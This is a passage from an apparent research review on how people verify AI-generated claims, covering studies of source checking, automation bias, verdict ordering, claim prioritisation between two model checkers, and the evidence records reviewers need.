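Participants most often looked for a source and compared it with the answer. This worked when they found the right passage, but text searches often failed because the model had paraphrased it. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Asking the model for sources was less reliable. One person asked three times and received invented references and two links that were only partly relevant. Another discarded a paper because a search tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

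Some participants compared answers from two models and were reassured when they matched. One also used a program to recalculate the values in a worked example, the only check described that involved a new computation.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues didn't measure how often each method succeeded, and thinking aloud reveals only decisions that people are aware of making. In surveys, people may overstate their diligence. *GhostCite* (2026) suggests that this happened in its survey, where 86.7% of respondents said they verified references but 41.5% also admitted to risky practices.

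### Seeing the AI's answer first

DeepFact's specialists had formed their own opinions before they saw an agent's answer. Reviewers usually see the AI answer first and then decide whether to accept it.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how different kinds of evidence affect whether people believe an AI answer. They gave 162 members of the public AI answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only an AI explanation.

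| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% | 80.8% |

*The catch and rejection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.*

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who read an explanation missed more than half of the errors. The rates in the table imply a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups. The explanations seem to have made people more lenient, and the paragraphs stricter, without much change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

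The explanations came from a model instructed to justify each answer, although the researchers told participants that another AI would check it. Explanations from a checker that looks for faults might do less harm. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text were the most accurate, though their lead over people given paragraphs could be due to chance.

Explanations were less harmful when people could also open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with two source documents one click away. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could use the verdict or ask for more research, and they used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation did not significantly change either figure.

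Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked when the evidence was behind a link to another site. Putting the passage on the same screen seems worthwhile, but the experiment had no group without evidence, so it can't show how many errors the documents helped people catch. Asking for more research is also easier than finding the correct answer.

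Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

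One remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that earlier research found this reduces the problem. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled short texts by what they reveal about the speaker and saw the model's labels only after choosing their own. The model then pointed out examples they had overlooked. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted results from papers first, GPT-4 checked them against the originals, and a person settled the differences.

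This order may help explain why DeepFact's specialists so rarely adopted an agent's mistake, but they also had more expertise and stronger incentives than the participants in the other experiments. Working in this order takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole check before getting any help. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a less time-consuming division of labour, in which people decide what information matters and the model only looks for it.

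### Which claims people should check

A person can rarely check every claim, so someone has to choose which ones to check. Suppose two checkers read a report with 200 claims, 20 of them false. Both flag the same 14 claims, of which 11 are false. They disagree about 18, of which 6 are false, and both pass the other 168, of which 3 are false.

| A person checks | Claims to check | Errors confirmed | Left unseen |
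|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 18 | 6 | Errors that both checkers passed, and true claims that both flagged |
| Every flag | 32 | 17 | Errors that both checkers passed |
| The highest-stakes claims | 32 | Depends on where the errors are | Errors in claims that seemed minor |
| A random sample of claims both passed | 32 | Probably none or one | Most individual errors, including all the flagged ones |

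Resolving disagreements is a good use of a reviewer's time. In DeepFact, specialists reviewed 621 claims in the first round but only 361, 247 and 182 in the next three, and the first round took about two thirds of their total hours. In a simulation, settling a random three quarters of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as high as settling them all, while settling only a quarter gave 76.2%.

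This method wrongly treats agreement as an answer. An August 2026 audit of German health-insurance websites avoids that mistake. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used software and language models to sort 56,198 pages by how urgently a specialist should look at them. Two models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged 182 suspicious passages. They disagreed on 44, which went into a queue for people to settle.

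Möller doesn't treat agreement between the two models as final, partly because both may have learned an outdated version of the law. Of the 138 passages on which the models agreed, both marked 58 for a further check and rated the other 80 as of little value. A reviewer who read only the disagreements would have skipped all 138, including the 58 marked for a check.

The audit also had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read 300 pages that the system had given low priority. It found a possible reason for review on 100 of them. Möller had deliberately chosen pages more likely to have problems, so the proportion can't be applied to all low-priority pages, and people didn't establish which of the 100 contained errors. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that low-priority pages have been checked.

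Checking the highest-stakes claims protects readers from the worst errors, provided someone can recognise those claims in advance. Huang and colleagues rated each claim's importance from 1 to 5. They took 75% of their sample from the top two levels and none from the lowest, and within each level they favoured claims that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. They found that 27.0% of the sampled claims, not counting the errors they had planted, were unsupported. That figure doesn't estimate the error rate of whole reports, because they deliberately sampled riskier claims. This method can miss a claim that looks like background but determines a later result, or one that the automatic checker wrongly accepted.

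A sensible plan is for human reviewers to check every high-stakes claim and every claim the AI checker flags, and to reserve some time for a random sample of the rest, which shows how many errors remain there. If the flags alone would take up all the reviewers' time, the checker needs a lower false-alarm rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, estimates that when about 2% of references are invented, one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best checkers is correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive.

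Estimates of the time that AI checking saves can be misleading. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), evaluators judged about 7,000 AI checks of fields in 200 applications and concluded that 76% had needed no human attention, meaning they were correct or obviously wrong. Evaluators could identify the correct ones only by reviewing them, so the figure doesn't mean they could safely have skipped 76% of the work.

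### What to give the reviewer

A reviewer works faster when the checker supplies its evidence in a form they can inspect. For the invented retry client, a useful record might look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim, as worded | "The client retries failed requests three times by default" |
| Meaning checked | What a new installation does |
| Exact evidence | The line `max_retries = 5` in the client's code, and the line in the configuration file that turns retries off |
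| Version | Release 4.2, with the configuration file supplied with it |
| Command and result | The exact command that sent one read request to a test server that rejects everything, and the server's log, which shows one request |
| Not checked | Write requests, other operating systems, earlier releases |
| Checker's verdict | Contradicted (hidden until the reviewer has answered) |

Reviewers should see the original wording, its location and a link to the full source. With a paraphrase, they would have to go back to the text searches that failed in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues. The quoted wording also needs checking, because in Möller's audit, software couldn't find the quoted passage on the page for 4,631 of 35,998 records, or about 13%.

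Reviewers also need to know where the evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the names of their sources, and participants complained that they couldn't fully trust the documents. Some instead treated statistics as a sign of reliability, though an unreliable source can include them just as easily.

*HALLMARK* recommends that when a checker flags a reference, it name each database it queried and what each returned, so that the author can challenge the result. A reviewer can follow up on "not found in Crossref" but not on "probably invented." Before anyone publishes a finding about an insurer, Möller also requires preserved context, a check of the official source where one applies, a review of the counterarguments, and a documented human decision.

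The list of things not checked is easy to leave out, but the reviewer needs it to decide whether to sign off. In the retry example, the evidence justifies rejecting the claim only for read requests on one release. If the report's author then writes that the client never retries, the reviewer can see from the record that nobody tested write requests.
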